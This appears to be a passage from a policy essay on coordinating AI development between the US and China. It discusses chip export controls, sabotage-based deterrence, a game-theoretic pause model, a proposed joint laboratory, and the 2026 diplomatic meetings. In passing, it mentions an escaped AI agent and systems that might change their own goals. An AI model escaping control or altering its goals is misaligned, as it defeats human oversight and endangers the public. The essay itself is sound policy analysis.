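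Export controls give a government leverage only if it is willing to relax them. If China expects them to stay whatever it does, it has no reason to accept a limit on AI in exchange. Amodei wants to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". The controls also provide less leverage as China builds its own chips. Bessent says Chinese buyers are ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can get under licence.

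Supporters can reply that the controls are worth having without a deal because they protect the US lead. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that wanted to bargain could license a fixed number of chips each quarter for as long as inspectors confirmed that China was keeping its side. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that one of three export bills Amodei supports would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad. That tracking would make such a bargain easier to check.

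*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, compares deterrence in AI to nuclear deterrence. If one state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals can sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and eventually with strikes on its data centres. Each state knows this, so it has less reason to try.

In theory, even a modest threat could deter either state from breaking a pause. In the earlier example of level states with *C* = 1, racing alone is worth 0.57 and a joint pause 0.50, so each would break the pause. If the rival has a chance *k* of wrecking the racer's project and leaving it with nothing, racing alone is worth 0.57(1 − *k*), which falls below 0.50 once *k* passes about 13%.

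A nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, but a state that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project has to act before the rival wins, and it can't see how close the rival is. If it waits too long, the threat is useless. If it acts on a false alarm, it may have attacked another nuclear power over a harmless training run. An attack on a building also doesn't destroy the algorithms developed there. Hendrycks and his co-authors would reduce these dangers by making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centres far from cities. I doubt that this would be enough in a crisis. Goldstein and Salib warn that a state which expects its rival to leap ahead may prefer a war now to a war later. The threat may be most useful as a reason for both governments to allow inspections, since a state that can see its rival's data centres has less need to bomb them.

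*AI 2040: Plan A* proposes that governments manage the pace of AI development together instead of threatening each other. Goldstein and Salib offer a concrete version of such a plan, a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive. The two countries would have equal control and receive equal shares of the profits through tax. Both would get the most powerful systems at the same time, so neither could use a sudden lead against the other.

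The joint laboratory would have to stay ahead of every national one, or each side would suspect the other of keeping something better at home. American companies lead today, and it is hard to imagine a president sharing that lead equally with China. Goldstein and Salib also cite New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, as proof that transparency is possible. They admit that its inspections broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine, but blame the breakdown on Russian recklessness. A sceptic would expect inspections under an AI treaty to break down in the same way during a crisis over Taiwan.

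The United States and China can start small by testing models together, and so learn how to inspect each other before anything important depends on it. But a joint plan takes years to build, and if recursive self-improvement arrives in 2027, a treaty will probably come too late.

### What the two governments have done

The AI company employees' letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, put the idea of a shared slowdown in front of politicians. Amodei used the letter's title for his September essay and made coordination with authoritarian governments his third step. Washington took up part of the idea within two weeks:

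- On 25 September, after Xi's visit, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet again by November. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails.
- On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue should exchange good practice for testing models before release and for keeping people in command of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two countries' interests not always to coincide.
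- On 19 November, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi reached the understanding on military AI. It appears in none of the written statements, VOA found.
- On the same trip Trump told other leaders that his country opposed "anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).
- The next day he announced "joint guardrails" with China. He told Fox News that he was open to reasonable rules, but not if they would destroy "trillions of dollars of value".
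- The two governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, with Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in charge, United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported.

The next presidential meeting is due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. So far the two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but neither has agreed to slow AI development. Warnings would still be useful, because a government that hears quickly about an escaped AI agent is less likely to mistake it for an attack.

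China's official statements favour cooperation but don't mention a slowdown. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the State Council, China's cabinet, described the September agreement in almost the same words as the White House, but used "AI" instead of "super intelligence". Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no limits on weapons.

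An editorial in the state newspaper China Daily on 12 November put cooperation first, with measured competition and manageable differences. It accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. In July Xi had said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country".

Senior Chinese advisers were blunter after Amodei and Altman published their essays on 30 November. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that development matters more than anything else and that China shouldn't restrain its industry needlessly. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that Gao would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute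 for AI strategy, proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said recursive self-improvement had already begun, but he didn't want to slow development either.

These positions overlap with Washington's more than the rhetoric suggests. Neither government wants a pause. Both say they want people to stay in control, and both accept incident reports. In Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, Gilad Abiri argued on 24 November that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had already put pre-release testing on the agenda. An agreement on that would be a confinement rule, and because a country would gain little by breaking it, it could survive considerable mistrust. It would be a sign of progress if the two sides ran the same test on one American and one Chinese model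 and exchanged the results.

### Keeping the lead while negotiating

Amodei and Anthropic think democracies should negotiate while they lead in AI. In his September essay, Amodei says that a company which refuses to build AI may leave it to authoritarian powers. Anthropic says the Chinese Communist Party, which it distinguishes from the Chinese people, already uses AI to censor speech, repress dissidents and hack foreign governments and companies. On this view, a lead also leaves room for caution. Bessent adds that attackers already use Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

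The model of Roussel and colleagues supports part of this. In it, a leader that has an 88% chance of winning and sets *C* at 2 will pause even though its rival races. The laggard then wins 38% of the time and causes a catastrophe in 15% of those cases, so the total risk is 5.7%, compared with 15% when two evenly matched states race. Parity is safer only if the two states have more than a 62% chance of settling on a joint pause, and little since September suggests their chances are that good.

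Critics say that the policy keeps the race going. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Amodei treats China as an existential threat when its people have the same basic desires and fears as anyone else, and argues for working through international institutions. Häggström compares the AI race to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 km/h, and thinks the driver has to stop. He took Amodei's September proposal as an offer to slow to 50 km/h, but revised that to 85 after the November essay.

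Export controls are meant to widen the gap, but in the model a wider gap makes the laggard harder to bring into a joint pause. *C* must reach 1.6 for it to join at parity, but 3.6 when the leader has an 88% chance of winning. The two parts of Amodei's third step, coordinating with China and keeping the chip controls, therefore conflict. China Daily makes much the same complaint from the Chinese side.

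Amodei could answer that a lead protects against the more likely outcome, which is no agreement. This is fair if the leader uses its lead for safety work, as the leader in the model does. Anthropic has so far used six weeks of its lead this way. Trump and Bessent talk about the lead as something to preserve, but an unused lead gives China no evidence of restraint and gives safety researchers no extra time. Officials in Beijing can make the same argument, that they must not let a hostile power get there first.
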